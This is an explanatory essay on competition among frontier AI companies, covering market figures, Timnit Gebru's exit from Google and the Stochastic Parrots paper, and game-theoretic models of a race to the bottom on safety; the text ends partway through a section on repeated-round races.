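# Competition among large technology firms in AI: the risks to public safety and social benefit, and whether open or collaborative development can reduce them

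## Which firms are competing in AI, and what is the worry?

Since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, a small group of American companies has competed to build and sell ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI). The largest spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on the chips and data centres that AI needs, and new models sometimes appear within days of one another. Critics argue that this competition endangers the public and wastes much of the good that AI could do. One critic is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studied AI ethics at Google until 2020, when, by her account, the company forced her out.

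Most of the products, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. A frontier company is one that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Competition among these companies is an AI race to the extent that a firm gains by being first or ahead with a more capable system. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, none of the leading developers has defined what winning would mean. The article adds that a top test score is not the same as revenue, and that a cheap model that businesses use every day may never top a test.

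### The competitors

Seven companies matter most in this competition. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were large and profitable long before ChatGPT. Google makes the Gemini models and Meta makes the Muse models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power through their cloud businesses and offer Anthropic's models to their cloud customers. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

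OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, are purely AI businesses. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI researchers who feared that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Both companies have relied on larger firms for funding. In December 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* listed Microsoft as OpenAI's main backer, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

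These firms are also one another's suppliers, customers and shareholders. Google and Microsoft bought Anthropic shares in a private sale in November 2026, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business, whose Grok competes with Claude, up to $120.5 billion for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Meta is among Anthropic's largest customers but has been looking for ways to buy less from it. A firm can therefore profit from a rival's success, so their interests are less opposed than the word "race" suggests.

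Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot compete too. The research organisation Epoch AI found that every model to lead its capability index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and adapt these models because their weights, the numbers learned in training, are public. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can inspect and rebuild it. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

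### What they compete for

The firms compete for users, revenue, skilled staff and computing power, and to build the most capable AI. OpenAI still leads among chatbot users, but by less than before. Parameter, citing the market-research firm Sensor Tower, put ChatGPT's share of web visits to the leading AI services at 50% in March 2026, down from 66% in July 2025, with Gemini at 22% and Claude at 10%. Web visits leave out phone apps and most business use. Anthropic earns its money largely from businesses. At the end of September 2026 it had 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year each, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

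Anthropic's history shows why staff matter. A group of researchers left one frontier company, started their own in 2021 and launched a competing product in early 2023. Computing power matters because training and running the models takes vast numbers of specialised chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. The Khaleej Times reported that Anthropic alone has promised its suppliers nearly $900 billion; the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the sum at roughly $800 billion.

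Investors care which firm leads in capability because many of them expect that lead to bring commercial success. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, a fund manager that put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before its listing, told reporters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". Managers also treat a rival's advance as a threat. Google reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared. Three years later, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red too and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects.

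### How close the contest is

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 standard tests into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI found that 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* overstates how much fiercer competition has become when it cites 17 changes of lead in Epoch's data, because Epoch counts models, not companies. For example, OpenAI's o1 displaced its own o1-mini in December 2024, and its GPT-5 displaced its o3-pro in August 2025. Epoch also counts a change of leader when the gap is within the margin of error.

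The autumn of 2026 gives better evidence of a close contest between companies. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini was the closest it had been to the frontier since February. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against Astra's 169. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and it matched Fable's score, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Shortly before, a separate index by the firm Artificial Analysis had Google at 59, Anthropic at 58, OpenAI at 57 and Meta at 50, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

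Spending plans have grown through the year. The table shows four of the firms' planned capital spending for 2026, in billions of dollars, as of January and October. Fitzgerald (2026) compiled the figures in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Company | January plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
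| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

These figures are forecasts of all capital spending, most of which goes to chips and data centers. SpaceX planned to spend a further $88.1 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

Revenue figures for the two younger companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, need more care. Both are run rates, which scale recent sales up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to an unaudited figure in its stock-market filing. Its actual revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion. OpenAI's figure comes only from an anonymous source, who told Reuters that the company had given investors a run rate of $50 billion and a projection of $70 billion by the end of the year. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026)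 noted that OpenAI declined to comment.

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first company devoted to frontier AI to list its shares. Google's parent, Alphabet, and SpaceX were already listed, but they also have other businesses. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock-market debut on record, and a private sale of shares raised another $26 billion. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar rights, or about $1.1 trillion without them. A year earlier, Asianet Newsable had reported its latest valuation as about $180 billion. The new valuation depends on expected growth, since Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. OpenAI may list its shares in 2027.

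### Two claims about harm

Economists define an externality as a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making a decision, who therefore have little reason to consider it. A driver who joins a crowded road thinks about her own delay, but not about the extra minute she adds to the trip of everyone behind her. Similarly, if a company releases an AI model that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss.

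The safety claim is that competition makes firms neglect such costs even more. A firm that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, while much of the protection goes to strangers. Each competitor may then lower its safety effort because the others might, in a race to the bottom that leaves all of them less safe than any of them wants.

Journalists were voicing the fear within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In January 2023, Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* described how OpenAI had released its image generator Dall-E 2 with limits meant to prevent abuse, and how a smaller rival, Stable Diffusion, then drew attention away from it with a similar service that had far fewer limits. This supports the idea that a laxer product can win an audience, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI loosened its own limits in response. Altman's "code red" is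 weak evidence too, because the work that OpenAI reportedly set aside was on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and a personal assistant, not safety tests.

Frontier companies answer the safety claim in part with safety frameworks, which are their own written rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before they continue training it or release it. The companies can change these rules themselves. In its prospectus, Anthropic conceded that building more advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm". Prospectuses list every conceivable risk, partly as a defence against lawsuits, so the admission is weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere. Mowshowitz drew more from the passages about rivals. He concluded that Anthropic expects to lose to them unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. The National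 reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, which counts somewhat against that reading.

The benefit claim is that the race draws money, researchers and computing power towards whatever wins customers or tops a test, and away from work that would help more people but earn its funder less. Meanwhile, others suffer harms such as lost jobs. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic promises to help cure major diseases such as cancer, but also warns of economic disruption on a larger scale than earlier technologies caused, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Critics who make the benefit claim doubt that a contest for market share will deliver the cures to everyone else at a fair price. Their claim could hold even if no AI system ever caused an accident, and a dangerous race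 could still produce many useful products.

### The claim that competition helps

Defenders of competition argue that it gives people better and cheaper products. Prices for a given level of AI performance are falling faster than they did for any other transformative technology, according to an Epoch report summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic, for example, priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below its predecessor, and in the same month Meta released a model for simple, repetitive tasks at 10 cents per million input tokens (fragments of words), as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported.

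It is harder to tell how much of this is due to rivalry, since better chips and methods would lower costs anyway. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported that OpenAI halved the price of a mid-tier model in response to Google's newest release, but by the article's own dates, the cut came two days before Google's announcement. OpenAI has told investors that lower prices brought more use and that further cuts were possible, as one would expect of a firm with competitors.

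The other half of the defence is that the market rewards trustworthy firms. A company known for good safety practice attracts staff and customers, so its rivals copy it in a race to the top. Events in September 2026 offer some support. Amodei called for the industry to slow its gains in capability and to admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too. Tom's Hardware suggested that Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate of invented answers could become a selling point with governments and institutions.

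But buyers reward reliability that they can see and that affects them. A bank notices when a model invents figures, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that can't help someone attack a third party. The harm to that third party is the externality. Staff and investors may care about such harm more than customers do, but they too have to judge a company largely by what it tells them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, argued that Anthropic's conduct did not match its words. Common Dreams reported his claim that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would override certain state AI laws and narrow the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has said he intends to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities.

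## What happened to Timnit Gebru at Google, and what does it show about competition?

Outsiders could judge AI companies better if the companies' own researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team at Google that did such research. Gebru's employment ended in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

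*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), published in Wired, describes the dispute in detail. Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family, came to the United States as a refugee and worked as an engineer at Apple before taking a doctorate at Stanford. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, published tests of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Products from companies including IBM and Microsoft were almost always right about white men but often wrong about Black women.

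Gebru joined Google that September. Her Ethical AI team had about a dozen members, and Google acted on some of their advice. It changed Gmail's suggested replies so they no longer treated an engineer as a man by default. It also limited its face-recognition service to recognizing public figures and sold it only to media customers it had vetted, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any purpose.

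### The demand to withdraw the paper

In June 2020 OpenAI drew wide attention with GPT-3, a large language model that wrote unusually fluent text. That September, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of the technology. Two other responsible AI teams at the company attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's. The same month she asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of such models. Bender had not, so they wrote a paper with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's students.

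Gebru told Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, and the company's communications department about the project. Dean replied that he would learn from reading it. Vice reported that she submitted the draft for internal review on 7 October and that Google approved it the next day. The authors then sent it to an academic conference on fairness and technology.

In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice and told her to withdraw the paper, or take the Google authors' names off it, by 27 November. By Gebru's account, Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about their objections. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had been told to read her a document listing the paper's alleged faults, but not to send it to her. According to Gebru's notes, the unnamed reviewers complained that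 the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture. They also claimed that Google had designed all its uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Gebru sent back six pages and asked how she could revise the paper. On 30 November Kacholia emailed Gebru to ask her to confirm that she would withdraw it or remove Google's name.

Gebru sent two emails the next day. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. If Google refused, she would leave once she had had time to prepare her team. The other email went to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain, the research division where she worked. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. Gebru told her colleagues to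 stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for acting on them, and accused the company of silencing marginalised people. She suggested looking for ways to put outside pressure on Google.

Kacholia replied on 2 December that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than she had proposed. Kacholia added that parts of the email to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". That evening Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

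### Fired or resigned?

Dean told staff the next day that Gebru had resigned. He said that she had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and that Google respected her decision to go. Gebru says she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday. Vice reported that Bengio, her manager, did not know of any resignation. It also reported that California law treats workers as fired if they offer to leave on a later date and the employer ends their job at once.

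The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Gebru said she would leave if Google refused her terms, and Google ended her job immediately instead of settling a date. Kacholia cited the email to the mailing list, not the paper, as the reason for the haste.

Dean gave two reasons for rejecting the paper. He wrote that the authors had shared it only a day before the conference deadline, although Google requires two weeks for review. He also said that they had ignored recent research on making large models more efficient and less biased.

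The deadline was a weak reason. Google Walkout for Real Change, an employees' group that organised protests in 2018, analysed the company's internal reviews and found that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. The group was campaigning for Gebru, so its figures deserve some caution, but Dean acknowledged that someone had approved the paper for submission.

As for the missing research, Bender said in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* that she was open to adding to the paper's 128 references. The magazine obtained the draft and found that it did mention work on smaller models and on measuring bias, though the authors thought these efforts insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature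 review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

Dean's criticisms might have justified a revision, and Gebru had asked how to make one, but the criticisms do not explain why Google would not discuss it with her. Simonite reported Google's explanation that managers feared she would spread their feedback around the company.

### The protest and the later departures

More than 2,000 Google employees and 2,600 outside supporters signed a letter of protest, by Vice's count. The letter alleged "unprecedented research censorship", Gizmodo reported. Gebru's team wrote separately to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and asked him to offer her a more senior job. According to Fortune (2020), the team argued that researchers like them must be free to challenge the company's short-term revenue plans and to examine competitors' AI.

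Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on alleged discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Bengio left for Apple after 14 years of AI work at Google.

Google's reputation suffered, as Dean acknowledged. The fairness conference dropped it as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, turned down a $60,000 grant. In a race to the top, such losses should have pushed Google towards more openness. It did make some concessions. NDTV carried a Bloomberg report that Dean was sorry for how he had handled the exit and that Google would grade executives on diversity goals. But the company tightened its control over research. A source at Google told Simonite that future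 projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. This gave the people responsible for a product more say over research into its faults.

### What the paper argued

The published version lists only four authors, including Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and omits three of the Google authors. Bender (2021) later credited all seven in a talk with the same title as the paper, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*.

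In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used earlier findings, not new experiments, to ask whether researchers should keep making language models bigger. They made four arguments for caution.

**Emissions and financial cost.** The paper took its figures from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimated the carbon dioxide emissions from training several models. It estimated that training BERT, a language model that Google uses in its search engine, would emit about 1,438 pounds, nearly three-quarters of one passenger's share of a round-trip flight between New York and San Francisco. The largest estimate was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, for a neural architecture search, in which software tests many model designs to find a better one.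 The search cost at least $150,000 in computing time, and the winning design raised a standard score for English-to-German translation by just 0.1 points.

Bender and colleagues were concerned above all with who is harmed by the emissions from large English-language models, which economists would call an externality. They argued that the models mostly benefit people who are already well off, while climate change does the most damage in places such as the Maldives and Sudan. Nobody was building comparable models for the languages spoken there, so the people most harmed did not get the product.

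Companies train language models on text from the internet. Gebru and her co-authors argued that these datasets were too large to document and that a large dataset is not necessarily diverse. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. According to a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filters can distort the data further. The developers of one large dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which removed pornography but also, the authors argued, much writing by gay and transgender people.

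Researchers cannot find such problems in undocumented data, and some datasets are too large to document after they have been collected. The authors called this "documentation debt". They proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can document. This would have prevented developers from training on most of the web, so a company that was alone in following the rule would probably have fallen behind its competitors.

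**Misdirected research effort.** The authors also argued that work on large models draws researchers away from other valuable work. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cited the original BERT paper. Many researchers were measuring how well BERT and similar models did on tests of language understanding, or writing new tests once the models had beaten the old ones. Some of the high scores came from clues in the questions that were unrelated to understanding, and those scores fell when other researchers removed the clues.

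The authors wanted more work on systems that capture meaning and on methods that need less data. Such methods would also help speakers of neglected languages. More than 90% of the world's languages, used by over a billion people, had little or no support from language technology. This is the closest the paper comes to the claim that the AI race puts social benefit at risk.

**Fluent text mistaken for understanding.** A language model learns which words tend to follow which. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that it therefore strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Readers see meaning in the output anyway, because people always interpret language as if someone intended something by it. They may then trust the text even though nobody is accountable for its truth. In 2017, for example,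 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The paper also warned that extremists could use models to fill recruitment forums with imaginary supporters.

### How the carbon figure went wrong

The 284-tonne estimate was far too high. Strubell and colleagues never ran the architecture search, although Bender and colleagues wrote that they had. Strubell's team started from Google's published figure of 979 million training steps and calculated that eight general-purpose graphics chips would need 274,120 hours. They multiplied the hours by the hardware's power use, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the energy to emissions using the average for American electricity.

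In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the figure for the search Google had actually run, on the equipment it had used. They got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original estimate, which MIT Technology Review had told its readers to treat as a minimum. Part of the difference came from Google's own chips, which did this kind of work with about a sixth of the energy.

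This gives some support to Dean's complaint about energy. But the correction came out in April 2021, four months after the dispute, so Gebru could not have cited it. Most of its authors, including Dean, worked at Google, and they had data that outsiders lacked. Patterson and colleagues wrote that developers rarely publish the necessary details and that others struggle to recover them later. They still put the emissions from training Google's chatbot Meena at 96 tonnes. They also noted that most companies use more energy running a model for customers than training it, and neither team's training figures include the energy used to run models.

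### How the warnings look now

The warning about money has held up best, since no university can match what the largest firms now spend on chips and data centres. On energy, Patterson and colleagues wrote that the long-feared explosion in energy use had not happened. They cited a finding that data centres used only 6% more energy than in 2010, even though their computing capacity had grown by 550%. AI computing capacity has since grown so fast that efficiency would have to improve extremely quickly to keep up.

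Frontier companies also still publish little about their training data, so outsiders cannot check it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in how people speak about social issues. That prediction looks weaker now that companies release new models every few months, although a release does not always mean that they have trained a model from scratch.

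The most disputed claim is that language models understand nothing. The authors' argument depended on models learning only from the form of text. Developers now also train models on images and reward them for working code and correct answers to math problems. Supporters of the parrot argument can reply that a model can succeed at a task without meaning anything by its words. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "understanding". The authors tied it to an intention to communicate, while many of their opponents would accept reliable performance as sufficient.

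For public safety, a model's performance matters more than whether it understands. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers is dangerous even if it doesn't understand what a hospital is. The paper is a poor guide to such dangers, because the harms it describes come mostly from biased, false or abusive text. But it was right that fluent mistakes would be a lasting problem, since companies still compete to reduce how often their models invent answers.

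The authors' claim about opportunity cost is harder to judge. Bigger models brought the industry enormous revenue and much more capable products, but nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved with smaller, better-documented datasets.

### Did competition cause the dispute?

There is good evidence that Google had a commercial motive. BERT helped run its search engine, which brought in $26.3 billion in one quarter of 2020, according to Vice. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that papers met more resistance the closer they came to search and advertising. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained that company lawyers had toned down a different paper on language models and removed references to Google's technology. Months after Gebru left, Google announced that language models would become more central to search. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google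 employee who was then leading the AI Now Institute at New York University, told Vice that the company wanted to keep this revenue without making the changes its ethics researchers called for.

But a monopoly would want to protect its main product too. Blaming competition requires evidence that Google acted because of a rival, and there is little. None of the managers in Simonite's account cited OpenAI or any other competitor as a reason to block the paper, and the authors criticised OpenAI's GPT-3 as well as BERT. The timing is some indirect evidence, since GPT-3 had appeared five months earlier, OpenAI had a billion dollars from Microsoft, and Google was working on more powerful models of its own.

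Google's other decisions at the time suggest that it was not rushing to release products. ChatGPT was still two years away. Google had already built Meena, a chatbot that could discuss any subject, but had not released it to the public. It had also given up possible revenue from face recognition to Microsoft and Amazon, partly on the advice of Gebru's team.

Conflict at work may explain Gebru's exit as much as commerce does. Two months after joining Google, she took part in a mass walkout over its treatment of women. She then wrote about "toxic men" at the company on an internal mailing list, and Dean and a human resources representative called her to a meeting about it. She and a colleague also faced a defamation claim over their warning about a man accused of sexual harassment, and later hired their own lawyers because Google's had not defended them. One Google researcher told Simonite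 that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm". Gebru admitted that speaking out had made her enemies, but said that as a Black woman she had to do it. She blamed her exit on racism and sexism as well as censorship. Others suspected a turf war with teams that worked more closely with product managers.

These explanations are compatible. Managers who already found Gebru difficult may have had less patience with her paper because it criticised a valuable technology, and her email to the mailing list may then have triggered her departure.

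Gebru was working at Microsoft when she published the gender tests, in which Microsoft's own product did badly, and she had given her bosses little notice. A product manager questioned her about the study, and the research lab then promoted newspaper coverage of it on its homepage. Microsoft was also competing in AI, so competition alone does not make a company suppress criticism. Microsoft kept its research division fairly separate from the business, which probably helped, and face analysis mattered less to its income than search did to Google's. The Gebru case is therefore better evidence of what can happen when a company controls research into its own products than of how competition affects safety.

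### What Gebru says about the race

Gebru sees a race but disputes the usual explanation for it. In the 2021 paper, she and her co-authors described institutions as "seemingly competing to produce ever larger LMs", or language models. In a December 2021 Guardian article, she rejected executives' talk of an "arms race" and blamed concentrated power, arguing that the same few people set the agenda for large technology companies, research and government. In her view, innovation suffers when a few people build harmful technology and others have to spend their time preventing the harm. By then she had founded an independent research institute.

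Gebru took a similar position in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Gebru and her three named co-authors on the Stochastic Parrots paper replied that the letter's supporters were worrying about imaginary future minds while companies exploited workers and gathered power in the present. They accepted that companies were racing towards larger systems, but said that this was a series of choices made for profit and that society could do more than choose how fast to go. They wanted regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and answer for the harm their products do.

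On this view, a six-month pause would change little, because the same companies would still be in charge when it ended. Gebru's emphasis on choice usefully counters executives who present the race as inevitable. But an executive who agreed with her would still have to worry about losing customers to a less careful rival.

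## Why would competing firms take risks that none of them wants?

A race to the bottom on safety is a collective action problem, in which all the parties would be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

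### How one firm's saving spreads

Askell and her co-authors consider several companies building similar systems. Each would rather come first than second, and second than third. Staff and computing time used for testing can't be used to make the system more capable, so a company that trims its testing can release sooner. This raises its expected rank and lowers its rivals', which gives them a reason to trim their own testing. Once they have all cut back, the companies are in roughly the same order as before, but every system is riskier.

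The cuts can continue until winning is worth almost nothing to the winner. A company might even release a system it thought worse than no system at all, if it believed losing to a rival's system would be even worse.

Suppose two firms each decide whether to be careful. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both cut corners, each earns 1. If only one cuts corners, it earns 4 and the careful firm earns nothing. A firm earns 1 more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so both cut corners and each earns 1 instead of 3.

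Outside pressure can change a firm's best choice. A fine of 2 for cutting corners makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. Bad publicity is less reliable. Suppose it also costs a firm 2, but only if the rival has been careful, because otherwise customers have nowhere better to go. Each firm then does best by matching its rival, so being careful is the better choice only if a firm thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. This is why Askell and colleagues treated trust between companies as a condition for cooperation separate from rewards and penalties.

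Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet most do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought this was most likely because regulators, courts and customers make safety failures expensive for the firm responsible. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Buyers could not judge whether a complex model was safe, and its developers could barely measure the risk themselves. Much of the harm would fall on outsiders. And since no company can pay out more than it owns, a company that caused one of the largest disasters would pay for only part of the damage.

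Competition that hurts the competitors can still be good for everyone else. In a price war, each firm would prefer that all of them kept prices high, but customers gain from the lower prices. But when firms compete by cutting safety, outsiders bear part of the risk.

### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the race to the bottom into a small mathematical model. They worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Their model has *n* firms competing to build the first extremely powerful AI, and uses these quantities:

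- **Capability (c)** is how good a firm is at building the AI. The model gives each firm a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- **Safety level (s)** is a firm's choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **The leader's advantage (D)** is the gap in capability between the best firm and the runner-up. The paper writes it as Δ.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a firm minds a rival winning safely. At 0 it does not care who wins. At 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

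A firm's score is its capability, *c*, minus its level of precaution, *s*. The highest score wins, so a firm can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take the case where every firm knows every capability. If the leader picks safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by going just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about that much. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore undercuts the leader when

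*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The most safety the leader can afford is *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for losing. If the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up would have to drop to 0.2 to win, which would gain it nothing over the 0.2 it expects from losing.

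Both firms would be better off if both chose complete safety. The leader would still win, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the runner-up's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader did choose complete safety, the runner-up could win by setting its own safety level just below 0.8, which would give it an expected payoff of almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader knows this, so it cuts its own precautions first.

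In this model, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, not on how capable it is. Two excellent firms take no precautions if they are equally capable, while a mediocre firm can be completely safe if it is far enough ahead. More firms usually means a smaller lead. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, the expected lead is 1/(*n* + 1) with *n* firms. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so going from two firms to five lowers average safety from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the risk of disaster from 67% to 83%.

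The risk is lower when enmity is lower. At an enmity of 0.5, it is 42% with two firms and 67% with five. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that firms could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on aims or merging. Owning shares in a rival, as Google does in Anthropic, may have a similar effect. In 2018 OpenAI went further, at least in writing, by promising to stop competing with and start helping any careful, like-minded project that came close to building human-level AI first.

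### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when firms know less about their own and their rivals' capabilities. They concluded that the more firms know, the higher the risk. The table shows the risk of disaster calculated from their formulas. A higher µ means that skill matters more relative to corner-cutting.

| µ | Enmity | Firms | Firms know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
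|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. When a firm knows nothing about its position, taking more risk slightly raises its chance of winning but adds danger in every race it would have won anyway. A firm that learns it is weak has less to lose, because it would probably not have won.

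But the paper's general claim is too strong. If firms already know their own capabilities, also learning their rivals' capabilities raises the risk noticeably in only one row of the table, and lowers it in both rows where enmity is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged this exception in the body of the paper. A weak firm that knows only its own capability takes large risks because it assumes that others are probably ahead. If it can see that its only rival is much weaker, it can be more careful.

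AI companies today fall between these conditions. They publish test scores within hours of a release, and open-weight models let rivals study a product directly. But nobody knows how hard it is to build the kind of AI that the model describes, and Armstrong and colleagues thought this made companies effectively ignorant of their own capabilities.

The model shows which changes would raise or lower the risk, and that even well-informed firms with a strong interest in avoiding disaster can make it likely. Its percentages are not forecasts. Nobody can measure capability and safety on the same scale, so a lead of five points on Epoch AI's index cannot be converted into a value of *D*.

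### A race with many rounds

Real companies compete repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that cuts corners or reward one that does not. Askell and colleagues expected this to make cooperation easier than single-round models imply. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race of this kind in *To regulate or not*.

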